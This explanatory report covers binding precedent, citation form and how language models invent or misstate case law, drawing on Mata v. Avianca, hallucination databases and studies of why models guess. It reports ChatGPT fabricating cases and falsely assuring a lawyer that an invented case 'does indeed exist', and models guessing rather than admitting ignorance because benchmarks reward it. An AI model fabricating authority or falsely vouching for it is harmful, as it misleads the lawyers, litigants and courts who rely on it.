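# Can Language Models Find and Apply Binding Precedent Without Inventing It?

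## What makes a precedent binding, and what must a language model get right?

A precedent is an earlier court decision that a lawyer or judge uses to argue or decide a later case. In common-law countries such as England, the United States, Canada and Australia, a court must follow some precedents even if its judges think them mistaken. Lawyers call these binding authority. Other precedents are persuasive authority, which a court can choose to follow if it finds the reasoning good.

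Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write a legal argument with citations in seconds, and both lawyers and people who represent themselves use them to do so. The argument depends on the decisions it cites. A citation can look sound even if the decision does not exist, concerns something else, comes from a court whose rulings do not bind the court hearing the case, or lost its legal force years ago.

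### Why courts follow earlier decisions

A court, unlike a person, often cannot change its mind about something it has already decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains this by distinguishing two kinds of authority. An earlier decision has theoretical authority if it is good evidence of the right answer, for example because able judges heard a full argument. It has practical authority if it partly makes the law, so that what the court stated is the law because the court stated it. Common-law precedents have practical authority, so later courts must follow them as part of the law they are required to apply. This doctrine is called *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by things decided.

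In France, the official view is that judges only apply law that the legislature has made. A French judgment on civil wrongs must rest on an article of the Civil Code, although a vast body of case law shapes what the articles mean in practice. In most common-law countries, by contrast, large parts of contract, injury and property law are not based on statute. If the precedent behind an argument in those fields turns out not to exist, the argument may have no other legal support.

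The usual defence of the doctrine is practical. In the UK Supreme Court's *Willers v Joyce* (2016), Lord Neuberger wrote that unless junior courts accept the rulings of senior ones the law "becomes anarchic". In a 2018 report, the US Congressional Research Service added that settled questions save time and may encourage parties to settle out of court. Fairness is only a partial defence. Treating like cases alike is a good reason to follow a correct decision, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not justify repeating a wrong one. Under the common law, courts must sometimes repeat wrong decisions, though certain courts have a limited power to overrule, meaning to declare that an earlier decision is no longer law.

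A person or a language model might therefore correctly work out from general principles what a sensible court would decide, and still have no legal authority for that conclusion.

### Which courts must follow which

In an invented example, a thief breaks into a member's locker at a Boston gym and takes a watch. The member sues the gym in a Massachusetts trial court. The gym's lawyer cites *Dunn v. Harbor Baths*, an invented 2004 decision by the highest court of Massachusetts. The court ruled that a public bath did not have to pay for a bather's stolen purse, because its lockers were free and it had posted a sign with instructions to leave valuables at home. The trial judge must follow *Dunn* if it fits the facts, because the state's highest court decided it on a point of state law.

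In the simplest case, a lower court follows a higher one in the same system. The United States has many systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal and State Courts* (2023), the federal one has three main levels. Ninety-four district courts hold trials, thirteen courts of appeals review their decisions, and the US Supreme Court reviews some of the appeals courts' rulings. Twelve of the courts of appeals each cover a region, or circuit. The First Circuit covers Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico, and the Eleventh covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. A federal trial judge in Boston must follow the First Circuit and the Supreme Court, and may treat an Eleventh Circuit ruling as persuasive. Two circuits can therefore read the same federal statute in opposite ways, and each reading is binding within its own circuit until the Supreme Court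 settles the matter. The Supreme Court hears only about 50 to 80 appeals a year.

Each state also has its own courts, which are not beneath the federal ones. State courts must follow the US Supreme Court on federal law, but federal judges must accept a state's settled reading of its own law. U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* describes state courts as the final arbiters of their own laws. Suppose the gym member lives in New Hampshire and the watch was worth more than $75,000. The member could then sue in the federal court in Boston, but the judge would still have to apply *Dunn*.

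State courts matter because they receive far more cases than federal courts. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2014 estimate of more than 100 million state filings a year, compared with roughly 400,000 federal ones. State court names can also be misleading. New York's "Supreme Court" is a trial court, and its highest court is the Court of Appeals. Massachusetts and Maine both call their highest court the Supreme Judicial Court. Curtis argues in *State Court Structure and Precedent* that the simple federal picture of lower courts following higher ones does not fully apply in every state.

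*PriCL* (Backes, Bendun and colleagues, 2015), a proposal for expressing privacy case law in formal logic, analyses *Martino v. Barnett*, a 2004 decision in which West Virginia's highest court relied on persuasive authority. The court had to decide whether privacy law barred an insurer from disclosing a customer's details during a lawsuit. A federal trial court in the state had already ruled on the same question. The West Virginia judges wrote that this ruling "does not bind us" but adopted its reasoning, which they called "very persuasive and compelling".

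England has a single hierarchy of courts for most purposes. Circuit judges must follow the High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. High Court judges must follow the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. The Court of Appeal must follow the Supreme Court and, with a few exceptions, its own decisions. The Supreme Court replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in October 2009, according to UC Law San Francisco's *English Legal Research Guide*, so older decisions of the highest court appear under the House of Lords' name.

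Prestige alone does not make a ruling binding. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council is the final appeal court for several Commonwealth countries, and its judges are mostly the same people who sit in the UK Supreme Court. It is not a UK court, so its rulings carry great weight in England but do not bind English courts. The UK Supreme Court held in *Willers* that an English judge should never follow a Privy Council ruling over a binding English one, unless the Privy Council has expressly directed that its decision represents English law.

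### What binds, and how it stops binding

Only the holding of a judgment, or *ratio decidendi*, is binding. It is the part that settles the legal question before the court. In *Dunn*, the holding is roughly that a business that lends lockers free of charge and warns people about valuables need not pay for thefts from the lockers. Suppose the judges also remarked that a business that rents out its lockers would probably owe its customers more. Harbor Baths charged nothing, so the court did not need the remark to reach its result. Lawyers call such remarks dicta, or *obiter dicta*. They do not bind, though a later judge may find them persuasive.

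Judges rarely label their holdings, so a reader has to construct the holding from the whole judgment, and deciding how general to make it is often the hard part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manufacturer who had to compensate a woman made ill by a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The bottle could be described as a drink, a thing for human consumption, or an object that could injure someone if carelessly made. All three descriptions are accurate, but they lead to rules of different breadth. Theorists also disagree about whether the binding element is a rule, the principles behind it, or the outcome on the facts of the case.

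A precedent can lose its force if a higher court reverses it on appeal in the same case, a court with the power to do so overrules it in a later case, or a legislature replaces its rule with a statute. Lawyers call a decision "good law" if none of these has happened. The US Supreme Court says it needs more than disagreement to overrule one of its constitutional precedents. The 2018 Congressional Research Service study lists the factors the Court has weighed, including the quality of the earlier reasoning and how far people have relied on the ruling. The study's leading example of a precedent that survived was *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which kept the central holding of *Roe v. Wade* on abortion. The Court overruled both in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), so the study's account of *Casey*, though correct in 2018, would now mislead readers.

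Courts can also decline to apply a precedent that remains good law by distinguishing it, which means pointing to a factual difference and making a narrower ruling. Two formal limits apply. The new ruling must keep the factors in the old holding, and it must still produce the old result in the old case. Suppose the Boston gym also lent its lockers free and posted a sign, but its manager had known for a month that the locks were broken. The trial judge could rule that free lockers and a sign do not protect an owner who knows the locks are broken. If the locks at Harbor Baths worked, *Dunn* would have the same result under that rule. A trial judge can distinguish *Dunn* in this way despite having no power to overrule it.

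### How to read a citation

A citation gives the location of a decision. In *Legal Citation*, Loewe gives the example of a Texas court that said a defendant who seeks to win without a trial by arguing that the plaintiff sued too late "has the burden to conclusively establish that defense". The citation, with the housing body's name spelled out, is *KPMG Peat Marwick v. Harrison County Housing Finance Corp.*, 988 S.W.2d 746, 748 (Tex. 1999).

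| Part | In this citation | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *KPMG Peat Marwick v. Harrison County Housing Finance Corp.* | The parties |
| Volume | 988 | Which volume of the series to open |
| Reporter | S.W.2d | The published series of decisions, here the South Western Reporter, second series |
| First page | 746 | Where the decision starts |
| Pincite | 748 | The page with the quoted words |
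| Court | Tex. | The Supreme Court of Texas |
| Year | 1999 | When the court decided |

The court abbreviation in a citation is easy to skip, but it identifies the court that decided the case. "Tex." means the Texas Supreme Court, while "Tex. App.—Waco", in an example from the University of Houston-Downtown, means an intermediate appeals court. *Reno v. Flores*, 507 U.S. 292 (1993), has no court abbreviation because the reporter "U.S." contains US Supreme Court decisions. One decision may also appear in two or three reporters and have several correct citations. English judgments now carry a year, a court code and a serial number, and lawyers cite specific passages by paragraph number instead of page.

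A citation gives the year of a decision but doesn't show what happened to it afterward unless the writer adds that history. In *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cited the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Anastasoff v. United States*, noting that the Eighth Circuit had since vacated (cancelled) it but that it still had persuasive force. The case also depended on a Ninth Circuit rule that the court's own "unpublished" decisions were not binding precedent, so even a real ruling from the right court may not bind.

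Lawyers use a citator, a service such as Shepard's or KeyCite, to check how later courts have treated a decision. It lists the later cases that cite the decision and flags those that reversed, overruled, criticised or distinguished it. Lawyers still need to read the flagged cases, since a court may have overruled one point in a decision and left the rest in force.

### How a language model produces a citation

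A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's internal numbers so that it can assign a probability to every possible next token in a passage. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. This procedure produces the volume number in a citation the same way it produces the word "court", without looking up the cited page in a reporter. Because citations have a rigid form, a model can easily produce one that looks correct whether or not the case exists.

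In what researchers call closed-book use, a model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. Its answers can be outdated as well as invented. A model trained only on text from before 2022 would likely treat *Casey* as good law, although the Supreme Court overruled it that year.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a collection, such as a database of judgments, and the model then writes from the passages it finds. Some newer systems let the model run many searches and open the results itself. If the tool works, the cases are real and the user can check them. But a search can miss the case that matters, and the model still has to choose the right passage, read it correctly and determine whether the decision is binding.

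### Six questions to ask of a citation

A citation to precedent supports an argument in court only if it survives six questions, which serve as the yardstick for everything that follows.

1. Does the case exist?
2. Does it contain the quoted words?
3. Did the court hold the point?
4. Does it bind this court?
5. Is it still good law?
6. Does it govern these facts?

The gym's lawyer now has a language model draft the brief. If *Dunn v. Harbor Baths* does not exist, the citation is fabricated and the argument fails. The same is true if the volume and page are real but lead to some other case. Even if *Dunn* exists exactly as described above, the argument can still fail on any of the other questions.

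The draft may quote the judgment as saying "A posted warning ends the owner's responsibility" when the judgment contains no such sentence. The sentence might pass as a loose summary, but the quotation marks make it a false statement about what the judges wrote. Searching the text of the judgment for the quoted words is enough to check this.

Even when the words appear in the judgment, the third question remains. The sentence could come from a dissenting judge, or from the court's summary of an argument it went on to reject. The draft might overstate the ruling by claiming that *Dunn* protects any business with a sign, when the court relied on the sign and the free lockers together. The other side's draft could cite the remark about rented lockers as if the court had decided the point. Lawyers would call each of these misrepresented authority, and only someone who reads the judgment will catch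 them.

The same brief would fail the fourth question if the gym were in Portland, Maine. The case would still be real, the quotation accurate and the holding fairly stated, but Massachusetts law does not govern a Maine gym, and a Maine judge is free not to follow *Dunn*. A careless reader might miss this because both states call their top court the Supreme Judicial Court. A model cannot learn once, as a fact about the case, whether *Dunn* is binding, because that depends on the jurisdiction.

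Whether a case is good law likewise depends on the date. Suppose the gym is in Boston again, and that in 2019 the Supreme Judicial Court overruled *Dunn* or the legislature passed an act making businesses pay for thefts from their lockers. The text of the 2004 judgment would not change, so a model given only that text could not tell that *Dunn* was no longer good law.

The last question remains open even when the first five have good answers. If the Boston gym rents out its lockers for five dollars a month, the facts fall outside the holding, and *Dunn* offers at most an analogy. If the lockers are free but the manager knew about the broken locks, the facts fall inside the holding and the judge may still distinguish the case, though competent lawyers could disagree about whether the judge should. A database can usually answer the first two questions, but the answer to this one may be a matter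 of argument, so anyone testing a language model on it has to decide whose reading counts as correct.

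## What do court records show about invented and misused precedent?

The most informative court record of an invented precedent, and one of the earliest, comes from *Mata v. Avianca*. A lawyer asked ChatGPT for cases, received invented ones and filed them in a federal court in Manhattan. The trial judge questioned the lawyers under oath and obtained the history of their prompts, so a reader of his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) can follow each step from the first request to the penalty.

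### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers injuries on international flights. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the two-year period.

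Steven Schwartz did the research. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main commercial databases of case law. Its research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal decisions. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of search engine.

The lawyer's first prompt told the chatbot to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". The answer contained general remarks and the conclusion he wanted, but no cases. He then typed requests worded as if supporting decisions existed, such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

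One of the results was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation is complete and appears to identify a 2019 Eleventh Circuit ruling. The volume is real, but the reference leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court. Schwartz had only excerpts of *Varghese*. He testified that he had looked for the full decision and could not find it, but it is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before filing the brief or some weeks later. He did find two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase.

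The brief reached the court on 1 March 2023. Schwartz was not admitted to practise there, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the decisions, and that the few they had found did not support the points they were cited for. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the brief. Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find them, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that Schwartz had compiled, and reported that he could not find one case, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the *Varghese* court had supposedly cited.

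The excerpts contain errors that are apparent on reading. *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline refused to board him on an overbooked flight. One of its three named judges sits on another appeals court. Some of the precedents it cites do not exist, and others are real decisions on unrelated subjects. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as authority. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that *Varghese* was not a ruling of that court.

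Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May he filed screenshots as proof that the chatbot had misled him, which suggested that he had asked before relying on the case. In June he said that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was not real. Castel counted this change in his account as evidence of bad faith. The check could not have verified the case at either date, because ChatGPT generated its answer the same way it had generated the case, by predicting likely text.

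On 22 June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each real judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April.

Six decisions in the filing failed the first of the six questions, whether the case exists. Most of the real ones failed the third, whether the court held the point. Castel found that only one of them fully supported the point it was cited for, and another did so in part. The fourth question, whether a case binds the court, would have mattered too. Federal trial judges in Manhattan must follow the Second Circuit's published decisions, so *Varghese* would have been only persuasive there even if it had been real. *Miller v. United Airlines*, also invented, was labeled a Second Circuit case, so Castel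 would have had to follow it if it had been real and published.

Invented cases are also hard to get rid of. The counsel hired to defend the lawyers against sanctions listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of a brief, then caught the mistake. Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order as an appendix, so its text is now part of a genuine court document. Publishers of case law have had to decide how to mark invented citations that judges quote in real decisions, a problem that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses.

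### Real cases, false quotations

A citation check like the one Avianca's lawyers ran would have found nothing wrong with a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a fee dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The plaintiffs' lawyer had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense it. All the decisions he cited were real, but the quotations and some of the legal rules attributed to them were not, so the brief failed the second and third questions.

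The opposing lawyers caught the errors in January 2026. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions, so the defendants had to write to the court again. The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had left the citation check to a junior colleague and a paralegal. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500, but his clients still won the fee dispute.

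A federal court in Oregon dealt with a similar partial correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in December 2025. Vaquill, which sells legal data, reports that the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supported. The court called this a coverup. Deleting a citation doesn't correct a false claim that relied on it, and may make the claim harder to spot because readers no longer have a citation to check.

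### An invented case in a judge's order

The opposing side caught the invented cases in *Mata*, but in a custody dispute over a dog named Kyra, described by the technology news site Techdirt, the opposing lawyer helped spread one. The invented case passed from a Reddit post into a client's declaration, and then into a letter from the client's lawyer. The opposing lawyer included it in a draft order, which the judge signed, and the citation later appeared in the filings on appeal. Anyone along the way could have discovered that the case didn't exist by looking it up. The appeal court published its opinion to stress that judges, as well as lawyers, must confirm that the authorities before them are genuine.

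The legal damage stayed small because a trial judge's order binds the parties but generally not other courts. An appeals court that relied on an invented case in a published opinion would do more damage, because its ruling would be precedent that lower courts had to follow until it was overruled or withdrawn.

In few known cases was a judge responsible for the AI-generated error. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted four such US matters in 2025 and four more in 2026 up to late July. One entry from India, dated January 2026, attributes four invented cases to a judge. These counts may be especially incomplete because judges examine lawyers' citations as part of their work, while a judge's own citations are checked mainly when a party complains or appeals.

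### Errors without a chatbot, and errors after a warning

Schwartz knew that he was using ChatGPT, but lawyers can also encounter invented cases through an internet search. In England in 2026, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Advice to avoid chatbots would not have been enough to prevent the error, because the reference came from a search.

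Lawyers who are caught citing invented cases sometimes do it again. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent and promised that it would not happen again. A justice of the state's Supreme Court observed that he then cited more invented cases "at the end of the very next sentence". The court sanctioned him in April 2026.

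### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI-invented material in April 2025 because he could find little data on them. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026. To be included, a decision must discuss AI use in more than a passing reference, and the court or tribunal must normally also have found or implied that a party relied on invented material. *AI Hallucination Cases* makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin calls a judgment call.

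The database has grown quickly. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) gives a total of 719 in mid-December 2025. The total had doubled to 1,455 by the following May. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found 2,203 matters in October, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Robert reports a decline from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. This would be encouraging, since lawyers appear to be using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

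But the newest figures in a collection like this are always too low, because decisions take time to find. Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 entries for earlier years. The database held 719 entries in mid-December 2025, and at the pace of early 2026, the last two weeks of December would have added about 70. Charlotin therefore seems to have found some 150 older decisions after the year ended, an increase of about a fifth. If the third quarter of 2026 grows by a similar proportion, it will nearly match the current figure for the first quarter. The drop in the fourth quarter is larger and may be real, but that quarter also has the most decisions still to find.

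Charlotin himself told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." American courts receive about 100 million filings a year, and the database had 1,492 US entries in October 2026. The entries are few by comparison, but these figures don't give an error rate, because many filings contain no legal argument that could go wrong in this way, and nobody knows how many of the rest a language model helped to write.

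### Who files them

The United States accounts for about two thirds of the database, with 1,492 of 2,184 entries when Vaquill counted on 12 October 2026. Its share is high partly because court information is easier to obtain there, which Charlotin told Robert makes his US coverage particularly strong.

People who represented themselves accounted for 885 of the US entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). A handful involve experts, prosecutors or judges. Vaquill found that US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 for 2023 to 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October.

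The split is similar in Britain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a collection kept by a barrister, reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee classed 64% of them as involving litigants in person (people without a lawyer) and 18% as involving lawyers and law firms. The rest were mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals produced 24 of the entries, and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears matters such as tax appeals, produced 21. Lee's collection is looser than Charlotin's because it includes suspected and disputed incidents.

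In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined which lawyers get caught. She took the US lawyer cases that Charlotin had listed by 9 October 2025, removed duplicates and errors, and looked up the firm behind each of the remaining 114. Charlotin's database does not record firm size, so she used firms' websites and court dockets, and sometimes had to guess that a lawyer practised alone.

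Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 90% were small: 65 were solo practices and 51 had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the faulty document in 64 cases and the defendant's side in 35. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within thirty days.

Limited access to legal research, rather than carelessness, may explain why small and solo practices account for 90% of the errors in Pfefferkorn's sample. In *Mata*, the Levidow firm's lawyers lacked a subscription that would have let them research the federal question properly. Pfefferkorn also describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, but her figures do not include their share of all court filings. If they file, say, 70% of the briefs, then 90% of the errors is a moderate excess. Her sample is also old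 for this subject, as Vaquill's count of US lawyer cases a year later was about five times as large.

### Which questions the citations failed

Charlotin labels each entry by kind of error, and the labels match four of the six questions fairly closely. An entry can carry several labels. He coded *Mata*, for example, as having ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The table covers fifty decisions from the database dated 13 to 26 January 2026.

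| Question | Label in the database | Entries out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Fabricated case law | 47 |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | False quotes | 11 |
| Did the court hold the point? | Misrepresented case law | 14 |
| Does it bind this court? | None | – |
| Is it still good law? | Overturned case law | 2 |
| Does it govern these facts? | None | – |

Invented cases are the most common error in court records, but they are also the easiest to catch because a free lookup tool exposes them. Someone has to read a misrepresented case to discover the error. How often each error appears in the records therefore depends on what courts and opponents notice as well as what models get wrong, and the true share of misrepresented authority is probably higher than in these records.

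Even so, Demir counts 933 matters, 42% of the 2,203, in which a party cited a real authority for something it does not support. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, described a shift in this direction in February 2026, when it said the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of the law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

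Both January entries for overturned case law involved other errors. In *Tolbert v. State*, the Georgia Court of Appeals referred a lawyer to the state bar over a brief that also contained false quotations and misrepresented a case. In *Riverchase v. Goldwyn*, a Kansas appeals court warned a self-represented litigant who had also cited three invented cases. If a brief's only fault were relying on an overruled decision, the error would look like an ordinary mistake, and a judge would have little reason to mention AI.

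Court records of AI errors reveal even less about the two questions without a label. They contain almost no evidence of whether language models can tell binding from persuasive authority or apply a precedent correctly. A lawyer who cites a Massachusetts decision to a Maine judge as if it were binding has not invented anything, and neither has one who relies on a real holding that does not apply to the facts. In both cases, the judge rejects the argument and moves on.

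### What the counts leave out

The database omits errors that nobody notices, errors that no judge writes about at some length, and errors discussed in decisions that Charlotin doesn't find.

UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy appeal in which, according to a dissenting judge, "an astonishing number" of the citations in a creditor's brief were wrong or invented. The majority only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", so without the dissent, the published decision would have given little hint of what had happened.

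In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal judge in Kansas suspected that a self-represented plaintiff's brief contained invented material and warned him, but did not determine whether it did. Charlotin notes in his entry on the case that he ran his own checking software on the brief and identified at least two inventions and several misrepresentations. When nobody is suspicious, as in the dispute over Kyra before the appeal, court records don't show the errors at all.

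AI's role is also often a guess. Of the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill examined, 321 listed the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", while only 117 named one. Lee warns that inclusion in his British collection does not establish that anyone used AI.

A fluent citation to a case that never existed is strong evidence that a language model wrote it, since a person would have little reason to make one up and much to lose. A misdescribed or outdated case is weak evidence, because lawyers made both errors before they had language models. Castel's order in *Mata* mentions a lawyer whom an appeals court admonished in 2013 for using ellipses in a way that changed a court's holding, and one from 1993 who did not disclose that the only decision supporting an argument had been vacated on appeal. Some of Demir's 933 matters may include errors of this older kind.

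For similar reasons, the database cannot be used to rank the tools. ChatGPT appears in about 57 of the 117 US lawyer entries that name a tool, and it accounted for 18 of the 34 in Pfefferkorn's earlier sample. Products sold specifically to lawyers also appear in the records. ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot, and without figures for how often lawyers use each tool, its high count may only reflect its number of users.

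The records seldom identify the model version either. A decision from late 2026 may concern a brief written a year earlier with a model that its maker has since replaced. Charlotin attributes the recent decline to better models, which is plausible, but his data cannot confirm it.

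## How often do models invent cases from memory, and why?

Since court records do not give an error rate, researchers ask models for citations and check the answers. The error rates they report range from about 1% to more than 90%, mostly because the studies asked for different things and counted different things as errors. Their results are more consistent on which cases models get wrong. The less often a decision appears in a model's training text, the more likely the model is to get it wrong or invent another in its place.

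### Rules and arbitrary facts

Part of every citation follows rules. The *Federal Reporter* prints decisions of the federal appeals courts, so "F.3d", its third series, goes with the name of a circuit. Such patterns are so common in training data that models rarely break them. But no rule gives the volume and page, so nobody could work out from legal knowledge that *Reno v. Flores* starts on page 292 of volume 507 of the *U.S. Reports*.

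The citation to *Varghese*, the invented decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, followed all the rules of citation form and gave a real volume of the right reporter, but the case it named was not on the page it cited.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a theorem about hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. The theorem depends on the distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. A model can learn systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, by learning the rule. Arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, follow no rule, so a model cannot tell whether one is true if it did not see that fact in training.

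The theorem concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which software adjusts a model until it predicts a very large body of text well. Good prediction requires calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if statements it gives a certain probability turn up about that often in real text.

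Any new text will contain some facts that were not in the training text, so a calibrated model has to give some probability to statements it has never seen. Nothing in its training separates the true ones from the far more numerous false ones. This does no harm while the model only predicts what people have written. But when it writes, it will produce some of these unseen statements, and most of them will be false.

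The size of the reserve follows from an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next sighting is a new species is then about 20%. For a language model, the share of facts that appear exactly once in training plays the same part. Kalai and Vempala show that, with a probability of at least 99%,

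error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where F is the number of true facts, H the number of plausible false ones and n the number of training documents. For citations the last two terms hardly matter. If a reporter has 900 volumes of 1,000 pages, each case has one correct starting page and about 900,000 wrong ones, so 300F/H is about 0.03%.

The formula is a poor guide to the exact rate. According to *Innovation* (2026), a theory paper, one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless one also assumes something about how probable the unseen facts are. In experiments reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the strength of the relationship varied a great deal with the type and size of the model and with the data.

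Kalai and Vempala doubted that their theorem explains invented references, because authors and indexes advertise publications, so most titles should appear in the training text several times. They suggested limited capacity as another cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles. Both explanations probably apply to case law. Later opinions cite a leading Supreme Court decision thousands of times, so limited capacity is the likelier cause when a model gets its page number wrong. A trial judge's ruling on a discovery dispute may never be mentioned outside its own text, so the theorem could explain errors about it.

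### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model can avoid all of these errors by answering "I don't know". A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and declined all others would never invent a case. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) therefore hold in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Developers could teach a model to decline during the later training that makes it a useful assistant.

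A language model often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They attribute this to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a small chance of being right has a better expected score than an honest refusal. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If developers tune their models to do well on such tests, they reward guessing.

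Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and penalise wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t leaves p − t, so answering beats declining only when p is greater than t.

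With a threshold of t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should decline. At 95% it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. At exactly 90%, answering and declining have the same expected score. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where a wrong answer loses nothing and guessing always scores higher on average than declining. A lawyer's threshold for a citation should be far higher than 0.9, because a missing case usually weakens a brief a little, while an invented one can bring a sanction.

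Kalai and colleagues show what a model gains by guessing on such tests. They did not train models under both kinds of grading and compare the results, so their argument does not measure how much of the problem the tests cause.

### What four early models got wrong

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic measurement of model errors about case law. All the models it tested are now obsolete, but it is still the most detailed account of which cases models get wrong. The researchers drew 5,000 published decisions from each of the three levels of the federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. None of the models had a database to search.

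The queries covered 14 tasks. For nine of them, such as naming the court or the author of the majority opinion, Dahl and colleagues compared the answers with existing records. Across these nine tasks, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time.

The other five tasks, which included stating a case's central holding, had no ready answer key. Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, with a setting that lets the model's wording vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Each contradiction means at least one answer is wrong. On central holdings, at least 63% of the pairs contradicted each other. The true error rate must be higher, because this method misses errors that a model repeats in both answers.

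The table gives GPT-4's results when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| GPT-4's answers | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | Trial courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the wrong court | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Named the wrong author | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Contradicted itself on the central holding | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| Gave a wrong citation | 62% | 73% | 61% |
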